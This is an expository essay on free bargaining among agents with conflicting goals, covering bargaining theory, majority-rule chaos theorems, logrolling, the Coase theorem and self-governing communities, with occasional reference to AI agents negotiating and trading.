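# Free Bargaining Between Agents with Conflicting Goals and Beliefs: When It Works and When It Breaks Down

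## What free bargaining is, and what would count as chaos

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from cooperating try to agree on the terms. John Nash, the mathematician whose papers in the early 1950s founded the modern theory of bargaining, had in mind any situation where two people can help each other in more than one way. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) points out that this covers nearly all human dealings.

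Bargaining is free, or unstructured, when the parties may say and offer anything at any time. Many people use "free bargaining" more broadly, to mean a world in which agents settle their affairs by private deals and no central authority directs them. People have long disputed whether agents with conflicting goals and beliefs can live that way or would end in chaos.

Political philosophers ask this question about people with no ruler over them. Economists ask it about externalities, the effects of one party's conduct on others who had no say in it, such as factory smoke drifting over a laundry. Ronald Coase argued that the parties could often bargain over such harms themselves, and Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* revives that idea for AI agents. Researchers in distributed AI, the study of systems made of several interacting programs, took up the question in the 1980s. It is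 now a practical question too. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a surge in purchases made for ordinary consumers by personal AI agents such as Meta's Muse.

### Two agents and 100 units

An agent can be a person, a firm, a state or a program. Theorists represent its goals as utilities, numbers that measure how much it wants each outcome, and its beliefs as probabilities. To value an uncertain prospect, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Utilities need not be selfish, since an agent may want clean rivers or a rival's ruin as much as it wants money.

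Suppose Ann and Bob can run a market stall together and earn 100 units a day. If they fail to agree, each trades alone, and Ann earns 20 and Bob 30. This pair of fallbacks is the disagreement point. A deal is an agreement on who does what and who gets what, which here means a split of the 100 units. The fallbacks add up to 50, so working together creates a surplus of 50, and the two bargain only over how to divide that surplus. Ann will end up with between 20 and 70 units, and Bob with between 30 and 80.

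Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes a house sale with the same structure. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so they have £20,000 to divide. "No deal" could mean that Aruna ends the talks by accepting a firm offer she may have from another buyer, or that the talks continue while she still has the use of the house. Muthoo calls the rival offer her outside option and the use of the house her inside option, and analyses their effects on the price separately.

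Beliefs affect the bargain through the fallbacks. Suppose that Bob, working alone, earns 60 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one. If he thinks the two are equally likely, his fallback is 30. If he came to believe that three days in four would be dry, his fallback would rise to 45 and the surplus would shrink to 35, even though neither the weather nor the stall had changed.

A deal is individually rational when it leaves every party better off by its own judgment. (Many formal definitions also allow deals that leave a party as well off as before.) An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. A split of 95 for Ann and 5 for Bob is Pareto efficient because nothing goes unused, but it isn't individually rational because Bob would do better alone. A deal that gives each of them 40 and lets 20 units rot is individually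 rational but inefficient. Forty-nine splits in whole units, from 21 for Ann and 79 for Bob to 69 for Ann and 31 for Bob, pass both tests, as do many more in fractions. The definitions give no reason to pick one of these over another.

Sometimes the parties can reach the efficient outcome only with a side payment, a transfer that compensates someone for agreeing. Say that Ann and Bob each keep what they sell. On the main square Ann would sell 85 and Bob 15; on a side street each would sell 35. Bob could earn 30 alone, so he refuses the square, and they settle for the side street, where they earn 70 in total. If Ann can pay Bob 30 to come to the square, she keeps 55 and he gets 45, which is more than either would earn on the side street.

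### Agents without a common goal

Early distributed AI had little need for these ideas because its programs had the same goal, or goals that did not conflict. Researchers studied how the programs could help one another or avoid interfering with one another. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) called the assumption that goals don't conflict the benevolent agent assumption, and dropped it. Their examples were automated secretaries that schedule a meeting while each follows its own employer's wishes, and military vehicles from two allied armies with different goals. They noted that even enemy vehicles might both gain from delaying a fight.

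In their model, every agent has a set of possible moves, and a table gives each agent's payoff for every combination of moves. Each agent names an offer group, the set of combinations it would accept. The deal is the set of combinations that appear in every offer group. If it contains several, a fair arbiter picks one and the agents must carry it out. If it is empty, each agent makes the move it had chosen for itself. At the stall, Ann might list every split that gives her more than 20, and Bob every split that gives him more than 30, and the arbiter would choose from the overlap. If Ann listed only splits that gave her at least 65, and Bob only splits that gave him at least 60, the lists would not overlap, and Ann and Bob would each trade alone.

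Rosenschein and Genesereth proved that an agent can always rationally include its own favourite outcome in its offer. If the other agents have already settled their offers, it can also leave out every lesser outcome that gives it no more than it could get without a deal. If the others are rational too, it can leave out any outcome that is worse for everybody than some alternative. Earlier work on agents that could not communicate had failed to establish a comparable result, so the proof supports the idea that talk and promises help agents with different goals to coordinate. But the model is quite structured, because promises are binding and the arbiter decides how to divide the 50, which is what Ann and Bob would quarrel over.

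### Five kinds of structure

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, gave pairs of people ten seconds to divide a sum of money. The size of the sum was private information, meaning that one person knew it and the other could not check it. Both could make and change offers whenever they liked. Camerer and colleagues use "structure" to mean an offer procedure, that is, rules about who may make an offer and when, what the parties may say, and when the talks must end. Bargaining can also lack enforcement of contracts, default rights, a medium of exchange, or a rule for collective decisions.

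The procedure for making offers can change who gets what. In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) compare two procedures with turn-taking in a game where three players can earn 100 units together and less in smaller groups. In theory, player 1 gets 40 units under either procedure by moving first, compared with an average of about 27 across all possible orders. If player 3 moves last, after player 2, player 3's predicted share is 20 units under one procedure and 30 under the other. Any computer interface for an experiment imposes some procedure, so Chessa and colleagues call their own looser version "semi-structured". Groups that used it agreed on full cooperation more often than groups under the strict procedures.

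Enforcement is whatever makes the parties keep a deal, such as a court, a deposit, or software that pays out automatically. Without it, Ann has to wonder whether Bob will hand over her share at the end of the day. Enforcement also makes commitment easier, which means binding one's own future conduct in a way others can see and believe.

Default rights determine what each party may do or keep if there is no deal, so they shape the disagreement point before anyone makes an offer. If Bob owned the only pitch where Ann could trade, her fallback would be 0, and he could hope for nearly all of the 100 units.

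A medium of exchange makes side payments easy. Ann's payment of 30 to Bob requires money or another good they both value. Roberts describes one such medium for AI agents, an open payment protocol called x402. It lets the two sides settle by card, stablecoin (a digital token that tracks a currency), or any other form of payment they both accept.

A rule for collective decisions matters once there are three or more parties. It determines whether an agreement needs the consent of everyone, a majority, or only the parties who sign it.

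Settings that look free usually supply several of the five. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded office staff's belongings without a negotiating script, but the company supplied the marketplace and the budgets and promised that the trades would go through.

| Setting | Offer procedure | Enforcement | Default rights | Medium of exchange | Collective decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
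| Camerer and colleagues | Offers at any time within ten seconds | The experimenters pay out the agreed split | Both get nothing | Money | Both must agree |
| Rosenschein and Genesereth | Each agent names one offer group | Agents must carry out the deal | Each makes its own move | None | All must accept; an arbiter picks if several deals qualify |
| Anthropic | Free text, with agents called on at random | The company promises that trades will go through | Each person keeps their goods and budget | Dollars | None beyond the consent of buyer and seller |

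Two people can both praise free bargaining and want different things. An economist may want the state to define property, enforce contracts and issue money, then let people deal as they please. An anarchist may want the state to do none of this, but be happy with a village assembly with strict rules about who speaks when and how it decides. Evidence that trade flourishes under good courts supports the economist but doesn't test the anarchist's proposal.

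It also matters where the rules come from. Structure is imposed if the bargainers did not choose the rules, and self-chosen if they agreed to adopt them. The village assembly's structure could be either, depending on its history.

### Four failures

Unpredictability alone should not count as chaos. Camerer and colleagues reject the intuition that bargaining without a protocol allows no clear predictions. From the players' information and incentives alone, they derived that disagreements should become rarer as the sum at stake grows, and their experiment bore this out. The chaos that critics of free bargaining fear is better described as four separate failures, each of which an observer could check for.

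Impasse means the parties make no deal although one exists that all of them would prefer. Ann insists on 65 units and Bob on 60, so they trade alone. Together they earn 50 units a day less than they would with a deal.

Failure to agree counts as chaos only if a deal acceptable to both sides existed. If Ann could earn 60 alone and Bob 50, they would be right to reject a deal that earns them 100 together. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing language models as negotiators, separates cases in which some agreement would suit both sides from cases in which none would. Counting both kinds of failed talks together makes bargaining look worse than it is.

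Waste means that the parties reach a deal, but only after losing value to delay or conflict. Ann and Bob quarrel until 20 of the 100 units have spoiled, then share the remaining gain equally. Ann gets 35 units and Bob gets 45. If they had shared the gain equally on the first morning, Ann would have gotten 45 and Bob 55.

Strikes and wars are the usual examples of failed bargaining, but it is hard to say how much of the resulting loss should count as failure. Camerer and colleagues observe that the two sides could nearly always have reached the final bargain earlier and avoided the losses. Yet the standard explanation is that only a willingness to endure a strike can convince the other side that its offer is too low. If so, a strike is wasteful compared with what fully informed parties could achieve, but it may be unavoidable when the parties are not fully informed. Bargaining would not go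 better if delay harmed neither side. Muthoo argues that neither side would then have a reason to give way, and the likely result would be impasse.

Cycling is the endless replacement of one deal by another. Suppose any two of Ann, Bob and a newcomer, Cleo, can split 100 units and shut out the third. Ann and Bob agree on 50 each. Cleo then offers Bob 60 and keeps 40. Ann, who now has nothing, offers Cleo 50 and keeps 50. Each new deal is better than the last for both people who make it, but Bob now has nothing, so he has reason to make another offer.

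Coercion means that one party uses threats to get a deal. Suppose Ann earns 20 units a day from her stall, and Bob threatens to wreck it unless she works with him for 5 units a day. She accepts, since 5 is better than nothing.

A coerced deal can pass the usual tests. Bob's 95 and Ann's 5 use up all 100 units, so the outcome is Pareto efficient, and the deal leaves Ann better off than a wrecked stall would. It counts as coercion only when compared with what Ann would have had if Bob had left her alone. Detecting coercion therefore requires some view of default rights, and observers who disagree about who was entitled to what may also disagree about whether a demand was a threat or ordinary hard bargaining.

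Inequality is a separate complaint from chaos. If Ann immediately settles for 21 units and Bob takes 79, with no threats, none of the four failures has occurred, though the result may still seem unfair. Muthoo also separates efficiency from distribution, and gives a reason to expect unequal results even when bargaining runs smoothly. The more patient side gets more, and poor people and poor countries are seldom able to wait. In Anthropic's market, people whose agent was a weaker model got worse prices and did not notice. Critics of free bargaining often raise unfairness and disorder together, but the remedies differ. Redistribution before the talks could even out what each side would have if they failed without preventing an impasse, and a rule that speeds up agreement could leave the poorer side as badly off as before.

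There are three views on whether free bargaining leads to the four failures. Pessimists hold that agents with conflicting goals and no common authority will eventually deadlock, fight, overturn one another's deals or resort to threats. Coase's followers hold that where transaction costs (the costs of finding partners, negotiating, and checking and enforcing deals) are low enough, the parties will keep making deals until no mutual gains are left. Others, including the AI researcher Richard Ngo, expect bargainers to foresee these failures and agree on rules of their own.

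## The case that free deals end in disorder

The classic statement of the pessimists' case is *Leviathan*, by the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In chapter 13 he argued that people who live "without a common power to keep them all in awe" are at war. By war he meant a known readiness to fight more than actual fighting, and he thought this readiness was ruinous in itself, because nobody farms or builds if others may take the proceeds. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, he explained why such people can't just agree to stop. When two people promise to do things later, the one who performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after". Suppose Ann is to mind a stall all morning, and Bob promises to mind it all afternoon. Bob can take his share at noon and go home. Ann can foresee this, so she won't start. Hobbes wrote in chapter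 17 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and his remedy was for everyone to hand their power to one ruler or one assembly.

Hobbes's bargainers fail because they cannot trust one another. In the 1970s political scientists found that majority voting can also make a group fail, even when everyone in it is honest, peaceful and fully informed.

Ann, Bob and Cleo could go on replacing one two-person deal with another, and the same can happen if they divide the 100 units by majority vote and each votes for whichever division gives them more. With Ann's share written first, then Bob's, then Cleo's, 50-50-0 loses to 60-0-40, which loses to 0-45-55, which loses to 50-50-0.

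No division would end this, because at least one person always gets something, and the other two can vote to take that share and split it between them. An equal split, for example, loses to 50-50-0.

The three can also all end up much worse off by voting if proposals may leave part of the money unused. Suppose they start from an almost equal split, 34-33-33.

| Vote | New division | In favour | Against | Units unused |
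|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35-34-0 | Ann, Bob | Cleo | 31 |
| 2 | 36-0-1 | Ann, Cleo | Bob | 63 |
| 3 | 1-1-2 | Bob, Cleo | Ann | 96 |

Each vote takes a lot from one person and gives one unit to each of the other two. A different person loses each time, so a different majority supports each vote. After three votes, all three would rather be back at the start.

### The chaos theorems

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this can happen to almost any group that votes on more than one issue. He used the spatial model of voting, which Miller (2014) introduces in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. Each proposal is a point in a space with one dimension per issue. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it.

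Say Ann, Bob and Cleo must vote on a market's spending on lighting and cleaning. Ann wants to spend 20 on lighting and 60 on cleaning, Bob wants 40 and 20, and Cleo wants 60 and 40. A compromise of 40 on each would lose by two votes to one against a plan to spend 50 on lighting and 30 on cleaning, because that plan is closer to what both Bob and Cleo want.

With a single issue and an odd number of voters, the median voter's ideal point beats every alternative. With two or more issues, an unbeaten point requires a rare symmetry, which Charles Plott described in 1967. If the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal point, the unbeaten point must be one voter's ideal, and the other voters' ideals must form pairs on directly opposite sides of it. A slight change in one voter's wishes usually destroys the symmetry.

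McKelvey's 1976 theorem covers majority voting on two or more issues, where each voter prefers the proposal closer to their own ideal. If every possible outcome loses to some other by majority vote, a series of majority votes can lead from any outcome to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to nearly all continuous preferences, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Votes can then lead to almost any outcome, "even Pareto dominated points", meaning outcomes that are worse for everyone than some alternative.

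Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem covers groups that move by arbitrarily small steps. With smooth preferences and enough issues, such a group can still drift almost anywhere. With only two issues, it essentially stays among the Pareto efficient outcomes unless it makes larger jumps. Miller notes that people often confuse the two theorems.

Median lines explain why the chains work. A median line is a line through the space with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. Reflecting the group's current policy across this line gives its mirror image. Voters on the line are equally far from both policies, and voters beyond it are closer to the mirror image. With an odd number of voters, these two groups together form a majority, so a proposal just short of the mirror image will beat the current policy.

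Without Plott's symmetry, the median lines do not all cross at one point. The smallest circle that touches all of them is called the yolk, and its centre is roughly the middle of the electorate. For any current policy, at least one median line has both the policy and the yolk's centre on the same side. If the group votes to move the policy across that line, the policy ends up farther from the centre, and the group can repeat this as often as someone proposes it. A policy loses to every point that is closer to the centre by more than twice the yolk's radius. So once the policy is far enough out, a single vote can bring it back to any target someone chose at the start.

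These results alarmed many political scientists. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, wrote that many had inferred from the lack of an equilibrium that majority rule is weak, and that a society without an equilibrium might fall into continuous cyclic change. Fiorina and Shepsle (1982), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, summarized the mathematics as "when majority rule breaks down, it breaks down completely". They added that it almost always breaks down, though they also thought the theorems had caused "much mischief".

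William Riker, who drew some of the gloomiest conclusions, pointed out that losers can also bring in new issues. *Metapreferences and the Reasons for Stability in Social Choice* (Grofman and Uhlaner, 1985) recounts his main example, in which the American Whigs kept losing contests that set farming against commerce and brought slavery into the argument in the middle of the nineteenth century. If Riker was right, a settlement isn't safe even when it is unbeaten on the issues now under discussion. Agents who care about many things nearly always have another issue to raise.

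### The dispute over stable legislatures

Real parliaments don't keep repealing the laws they have just passed. In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why they were so stable, and credited vote trading, or logrolling. He and James Buchanan had already defended the practice in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. A minority that cares strongly about one issue can win it by trading away its votes on issues it cares less about.

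Suppose an awning is worth 30 units to Ann but would leave Bob and Cleo each 5 units worse off. A storeroom is worth 30 to Bob but would leave Ann and Cleo each 5 worse off. Voted on separately, each project loses two to one. If Ann and Bob agree to support each other's projects, both pass, Ann and Bob each gain 25, and Cleo loses 10. If Tullock was right that such deals keep a legislature steady, that would be good news for free bargaining.

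Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast answered in the same year that the stability came from restrictions on such deals. The example shows why the deals alone might not provide it. Cleo can offer to vote for Bob's storeroom if he drops the awning. Bob then gains 30 instead of 25, and Cleo loses 5 instead of 10. But Ann and Cleo each lose 5 from the storeroom, so they vote it down. With neither project in place, Ann and Bob have reason to trade votes again. Grofman and Uhlaner report that formal work had mostly concluded that vote trading does not produce stability.

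Shepsle and Weingast's main objection was that nothing forces legislators to keep such bargains. Unlike a party to a market contract, a legislator can't sue a partner who switches sides. If the awning comes up first and Bob votes for it, Ann gains by voting against his storeroom afterwards. This is Hobbes's problem of performing first. A legislator's reputation helps, but Shepsle and Weingast thought it an imperfect guarantee. They also pointed out that a bargain covering every contingency takes a lot of work to write, while a standing rule saves members from negotiating a new contract each time.

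In their account, a legislature is stable because its rules keep many possible deals from coming to a vote. For example, each committee handles its own subjects, and amendments must be relevant to the bill. They called the result a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that is stable under the rules even though some majority would prefer a different one.

Bob and Cleo wanted to replace the market's budget of 40 on each item with 50 on lighting and 30 on cleaning. If the market must vote on one item at a time, both changes fail, although the package as a whole would have passed. Only Cleo wants to raise lighting to 50, since Bob already has the 40 he wants and Ann wants less. Only Bob wants to cut cleaning to 30. The compromise of 40 on each item survives because 40 is the median preference for both, and Miller notes that such a combination of medians always exists.

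This kind of stability can block worthwhile projects. Under the same rule, the awning and the storeroom both fail, although together they would bring 60 units of benefit at a cost of 20. Ann and Bob could have paid Cleo a total of 15, leaving all three better off.

This evidence favors Shepsle and Weingast's view of legislatures, and it gives some support to pessimists about free bargaining. If even elected representatives who meet every week need rules to keep their bargains from collapsing, strangers with no rules may do worse. But Riker objected that people who disagree about outcomes will also disagree about rules, so the choice of rules might cycle in the same way.

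### Where majorities actually end up

As Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* explains, McKelvey showed that whoever controls the agenda can lead voters anywhere, and such a person would lead them to a chosen place. He did not prove that results will be random, though the word "chaos" suggests it. His theorem establishes that a chain of votes exists, but not that anybody will find it or that the voters will go along with it.

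According to Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, the agenda setter needs to know what everyone wants and be free to make as many proposals as necessary, in any order. The setter also needs voters who support a proposal even if it is only slightly better for them, and who don't look ahead to later votes.

The outcome is very different if Ann, Bob and Cleo know from the start which three proposals are coming. Ann can see that taking 36 units in the second vote will leave her with 1 after the third, so she and Bob stop at 35-34-0. Cleo gets nothing and 31 units still go to waste, but the group avoids the disastrous result of the third vote. The order of voting also matters. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the existing policy to the vote last, so a proposal can win only if a majority prefers it to the status quo.

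Even an agenda setter with obedient voters can move policy towards the centre much more easily than away from it. Feld and colleagues showed that the setter can reach any point closer to the yolk's centre in at most two votes, but each vote can move policy outward by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 1 and policy starts at a distance of 5, getting to a distance of 25 takes at least ten votes, and the proposals have to jump back and forth across the space. If custom also keeps every proposal within 6 units of current policy, one vote at a distance of 30 can move policy outward by only about 0.2.

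The smaller the yolk, the more reassuring this is. Feld and colleagues expected it to be small in most electorates, and to shrink relative to the spread of opinion as the number of voters grows. They conceded that majority rule is rather chaotic if the yolk is large.

People may also refuse to reopen a settled question for a tiny gain, which is one obstacle for the setter. A program can act on any gain, however small, and software agents that always did so would remove this obstacle. *Agenda Manipulation*, a forum post on the theorem, similarly suggests that these ideas may apply better to the preferences of machines.

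Some theorists have tried to identify the outcomes that majorities are likely to reach under any procedure. One proposal covers another if it beats the other and also beats everything that the other beats. The uncovered set contains every proposal that no other proposal covers. In the spatial model, this set lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre and inside the Pareto set, so it excludes outcomes that are worse for everybody than some alternative. Miller reports that theoretical models of electoral competition, strategic voting and committees whose members form coalitions freely all lead to outcomes in the uncovered set, and that various experimental and empirical results also fall there. Laboratory committees can make fairly predictable choices even when every proposal loses to some other.

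The uncovered set is much less useful when the only question is who gets how much. The lopsided division 1-1-98 loses to 50-50-0. But 50-50-0 loses to 0-60-40, which in turn loses to 1-1-98, because Ann prefers 1 to nothing and Cleo prefers 98 to 40. So 50-50-0 does not cover 1-1-98, and neither does any other division. Every division that uses all 100 units and gives each person something is uncovered. Majorities settle near the middle when many of them like it, but when people are only dividing money, there may be no such middle.

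Grofman and Uhlaner say that people almost never observe cyclical majorities, and Feld and Grofman call them very rare in actual decision-making. This is strong evidence against endless repeals and re-enactments, but weaker evidence that majority preferences aren't cyclical, because a group that never votes on all the alternatives may have a cycle without noticing it.

Shepsle and Weingast themselves distinguished preference cycles from voting cycles when they returned to Tullock's question in 2012. A preference cycle occurs in what majorities would choose if they voted on every pair of options, while a voting cycle occurs in the votes a group actually takes. Voting can stop even when preferences cycle, either because the rules limit further proposals or because nobody wants another long meeting. They concluded that cycling remains a theoretical concern, but that Tullock also had a point.

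Grofman and Uhlaner offer another reason for the votes to stop. People care about how a group decides as well as what it decides. Someone who thinks members should honour their commitments, or that the group should leave settled matters alone, may pass up a winning proposal. An outside analyst sees the old and new policies as two points in a space, but the members also consider the bargaining that produced the old one.

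Some writers see unstable majorities as a benefit. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* cites James Madison, who expected factions to have less influence in the nation as a whole than within a single state. National majorities would be coalitions of minority factions, which would make them easier to overturn. A group that loses today can hope to win next year, so it has a reason to keep following the rules.

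### Votes bind people who said no

The theorems about voting do not apply directly to free deals, which need the consent of everyone who is party to them. A majority can impose its decision on people who voted against it, and every step in the slide to 1-1-2 depended on this. If Ann, Bob and Cleo all had to agree to any change, they could never leave 34-33-33, because none of them could get more without someone else getting less.

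McKelvey extended his results to strong simple games, in which one camp always has the power to decide, however the group splits in two. A rule requiring unanimous consent isn't a strong simple game, because a single holdout can block everyone else but can't decide anything alone. Under unanimity, as Miller notes, every Pareto efficient outcome is unbeaten. Requiring everyone's consent therefore removes the cycling but makes impasse more likely. A division of 100-0-0 is as secure as an equal one, and a policy that made sense ten years ago stays in force as long as one person still likes it.

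But real deals seldom include everyone they affect. A factory and its landlord can agree to burn cheaper coal without asking the laundry next door, which leaves the laundry in much the same position as an outvoted minority. Two people can also shut out a third, as when Ann and Bob agreed to split 100 units and Cleo lured Bob away with an offer of 60. Nobody voted, and both parties consented to each new deal. The cycle could continue only because Bob was free to drop Ann. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes stated the rule that would have stopped him: "A former covenant makes void a later". If a court had enforced that rule, Cleo would have had to outbid Ann before Bob signed anything. In a game where every pair can be outbid (one with an empty core), even that bidding has no natural end.

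## The case that deals alone can coordinate agents

A laundry that suffers from a factory's smoke can pay the factory to burn cleaner coal. If the law already forbids the smoke, the factory can pay the laundry to put up with it. Economists had usually followed A. C. Pigou and looked instead to the state, which could tax the factory, make it pay for the damage or keep it out of the district. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that these remedies often give bad results because they consider only the harm to the laundry, when stopping the smoke also harms the factory. He thought that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and that the two sides could often work out for themselves which harm that was.

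### The confectioner and the doctor

One of Coase's examples is a London lawsuit from 1879. A confectioner in Wigmore Street had used two large mortars and pestles for decades. A doctor moved in behind him, and eight years later built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The noise and vibration kept the doctor from listening to his patients' chests. He sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

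Coase gave no figures for this case, but suppose the machinery adds £60 a week to the confectioner's income and the noise takes £40 a week from the doctor's. Having won in court, the doctor can insist on silence or sell his permission for anything above £40. The confectioner will pay anything below £60, so they might settle on £50 and the machinery would keep running. If the confectioner had won, he would have run the machinery without paying. The doctor would have offered up to £40 for silence, and the confectioner would have refused because stopping the machinery would lose him £60.

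Now suppose the noise costs the doctor £90 a week. The confectioner can't afford to buy permission, so if the doctor wins, the machinery stops. If the confectioner wins, the doctor pays him perhaps £75 to stop it. The last two columns of the table compare each man's income with what it would be in a quiet week when no money changes hands.

| Noise costs the doctor | Court's winner | Machinery | Payment | Confectioner | Doctor |
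|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | Doctor | Runs | £50 to the doctor | +£10 | +£10 |
| £40 | Confectioner | Runs | None | +£60 | −£40 |
| £90 | Doctor | Stops | None | £0 | £0 |
| £90 | Confectioner | Stops | £75 to the confectioner | +£75 | −£75 |

The ruling matters a great deal to the two men, since it shifts £50 a week between them in one case and £75 in the other, but it does not affect whether the machinery runs. They could also find something better than either noise or silence. If a wall that deadened the noise cost £15 a week, they would build it under either ruling, and the ruling would affect only who paid.

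Coase used figures in another example, in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. A third steer destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of it, so keeping it means giving up $3. Either way, he will keep the third steer only if it brings in more than $3 above its other costs.

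This holds even if the farmer misjudges the rancher's plans. Suppose he expects the rancher to keep four steers without payment, when the rancher would keep only three. The farmer may then pay more in total than he needed to, but going from three steers to two is still worth $3 to him. In this example, the mistaken belief changes the payment but not the size of the herd.

### Two versions of the theorem

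The economist George Stigler named this a theorem in 1966, though Coase had not presented it as one. Others have since stated it in many ways. Medema and Zerbe (1998), in *The Coase Theorem*, find two claims in these statements. The efficiency claim is that people will bargain their way to an efficient use of resources whoever holds the rights at the start. The invariance claim is that they will end up with the same use of resources whoever holds the rights at the start.

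Both claims assume that rights are clear and tradable, that the parties are rational, and that bargaining costs nothing. Most writers take costless bargaining to include full information, so that each side knows what the other stands to gain or lose. The invariance claim also assumes that holding a right does not change how much a person values it.

That assumption often fails. Suppose the doctor were instead a pensioner who can afford at most £50 a week for quiet, but would not give up a right to quiet for less than £80. If she has that right, the confectioner's £60 is too little to buy it, and the machinery stops. If he has the right to make noise, her £50 is too little to buy it, and the machinery runs. Both outcomes are efficient because neither leaves a further trade that both would accept.

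Gaps like hers are common because people are richer when they own a right, may have no close substitute for it, and tend to feel losses more keenly than gains. In surveys about environmental goods, people have asked for two to nineteen times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Medema and Zerbe conclude that the invariance claim fails because of these gaps but the efficiency claim still holds. The efficiency claim matters more for free bargaining, because if it holds there will be no impasse and no waste.

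### What Coase concluded

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", because real deals have transaction costs. The confectioner and the doctor would together gain £20 a week from a deal that kept the machinery running. If negotiating and policing the deal cost £25 a week, they would not make it. The court's ruling for the doctor would then stop the machinery permanently, although a ruling for the confectioner would have kept it running without a deal.

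So in practice it matters who gets the rights and what else people can do when bargaining costs too much. Coase considered several alternatives. One person could own both premises and decide how to use them, much as a firm replaces bargains among its members with instructions. A government could regulate, which he thought most likely to help with problems such as smoke, which affect many people. Or everyone could leave the harm alone if curing it would cost more than it was worth.

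Coase suspected that economists overrated regulation, but he did not think this suspicion was enough to decide where regulation should stop. That would take patient study of how markets, firms and governments handle such conflicts. By 1981 he had grown tired of theorists who preferred to study a world without transaction costs. Ellickson recounts in *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986) that Coase likened them to augurs inspecting "the entrails of a goose".

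### Is the theorem empty?

*The Coase theorem is tautological, incoherent or wrong*, a 1998 paper by the economist Dan Usher, argues that the theorem is empty. Allen (2014), in *The Coase theorem*, sets out Usher's reasoning in order to rebut it. Usher claimed that if bargaining cost nothing, the confectioner and the doctor would reach an efficient deal even if neither had any rights. Each would have some idea of how he would fare in a fight, and they could bargain from there. He concluded that the usual version of the theorem is wrong to require rights, and that without this requirement it reduces to the claim that people who can agree at no cost will agree.

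Allen replies that Usher has misunderstood both rights and transaction costs. Allen defines a property right as a real ability to carry out one's choices, whatever the law may be, and transaction costs as the costs of establishing and maintaining such rights. Two people who might fight over a field don't securely control it, so they face transaction costs and the theorem doesn't apply to them. But Allen arrives at his definition of transaction costs by asking which costs would make the theorem fail. This protects the theorem from counterexamples but makes it look more like the tautology that Usher said it was.

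A better answer derives the agreement from self-interest, as Medema and Zerbe do for parties with full information. Suppose the doctor has the right, the noise costs him £40, and the confectioner may make one offer. The confectioner knows the doctor would refuse £39 but accept £41, so he offers £41 and keeps the other £19 of the £60. The doctor accepts because he comes out £1 ahead. They reach the efficient outcome even though neither has promised to cooperate or cares about efficiency.

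This reply shows that the theorem has content, but the result depends on the confectioner knowing the doctor's limit and on a rule giving him the only offer. If both could make offers for as long as they liked, each might hold out for most of the £20. Usher (2008), in *Mysterious Bargaining*, objects more broadly that bargaining models predict agreement by assuming a shared sense of fairness or a fixed procedure, and real negotiators may have neither. Usher thinks that any confidence we have in bargaining must come from experience. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, develops a version of the theorem that he considers valid as economic logic, but few real bargainers may meet its assumptions.

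### Order without a ruler

Ellickson looked for that experience in Shasta County, a ranching area in northern California, where he did most of his interviews in 1982. Since 1945 the county's elected board had been able to change almost exactly the rule in Coase's cattle example, and it had done so dozens of times. On "open range", a rancher generally owed nothing if his cattle wandered onto unfenced land. Where the board had "closed" the range, he had to pay for any damage they did.

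As Coase's example would suggest, these changes in the law did not affect the fences between ranches and farms. But this was because neighbours mostly ignored the law instead of bargaining around each new rule. Learning and enforcing it was more trouble than a few trampled plants were worth. Coase's example was therefore right about the outcome but wrong about the reason, which was that transaction costs were high.

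Instead, the residents had their own rule that owners were responsible for their animals, whether the range was open or closed. They put up with small losses and kept a rough mental tally of who owed whom, which also included matters such as water and fence repairs. One man who lost $300 to $500 worth of hay to a neighbour's cattle turned down the neighbour's offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt. Many residents considered payment in money unfriendly. In most years, nobody in the county sued over stray livestock.

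An owner who let his animals roam could first expect his neighbours to gossip about him. If that didn't work, they might drive the cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had shot cattle. He thought fear of physical retaliation was one of the main reasons the county was orderly. A pessimist could fairly call this a mild version of Hobbes's readiness to fight, though here people used threats to uphold a rule that nearly everyone accepted.

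The system failed with one large rancher who didn't care what people thought of him. Neighbours complained to the cattlemen's association, but this made no difference. One of them sued, accepted a settlement of $400 including legal fees, and campaigned for the board to close the range. The customs depended on people valuing their reputations and expecting to be neighbours for years.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. Each user gains by taking more, but if everyone does, they can ruin the resource. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reports that just letting people talk led them to take less and earn more together, contrary to game theory's predictions. Large studies of forests around the world and irrigation in Nepal also gave her reason to doubt that governments always manage such resources better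 than their users.

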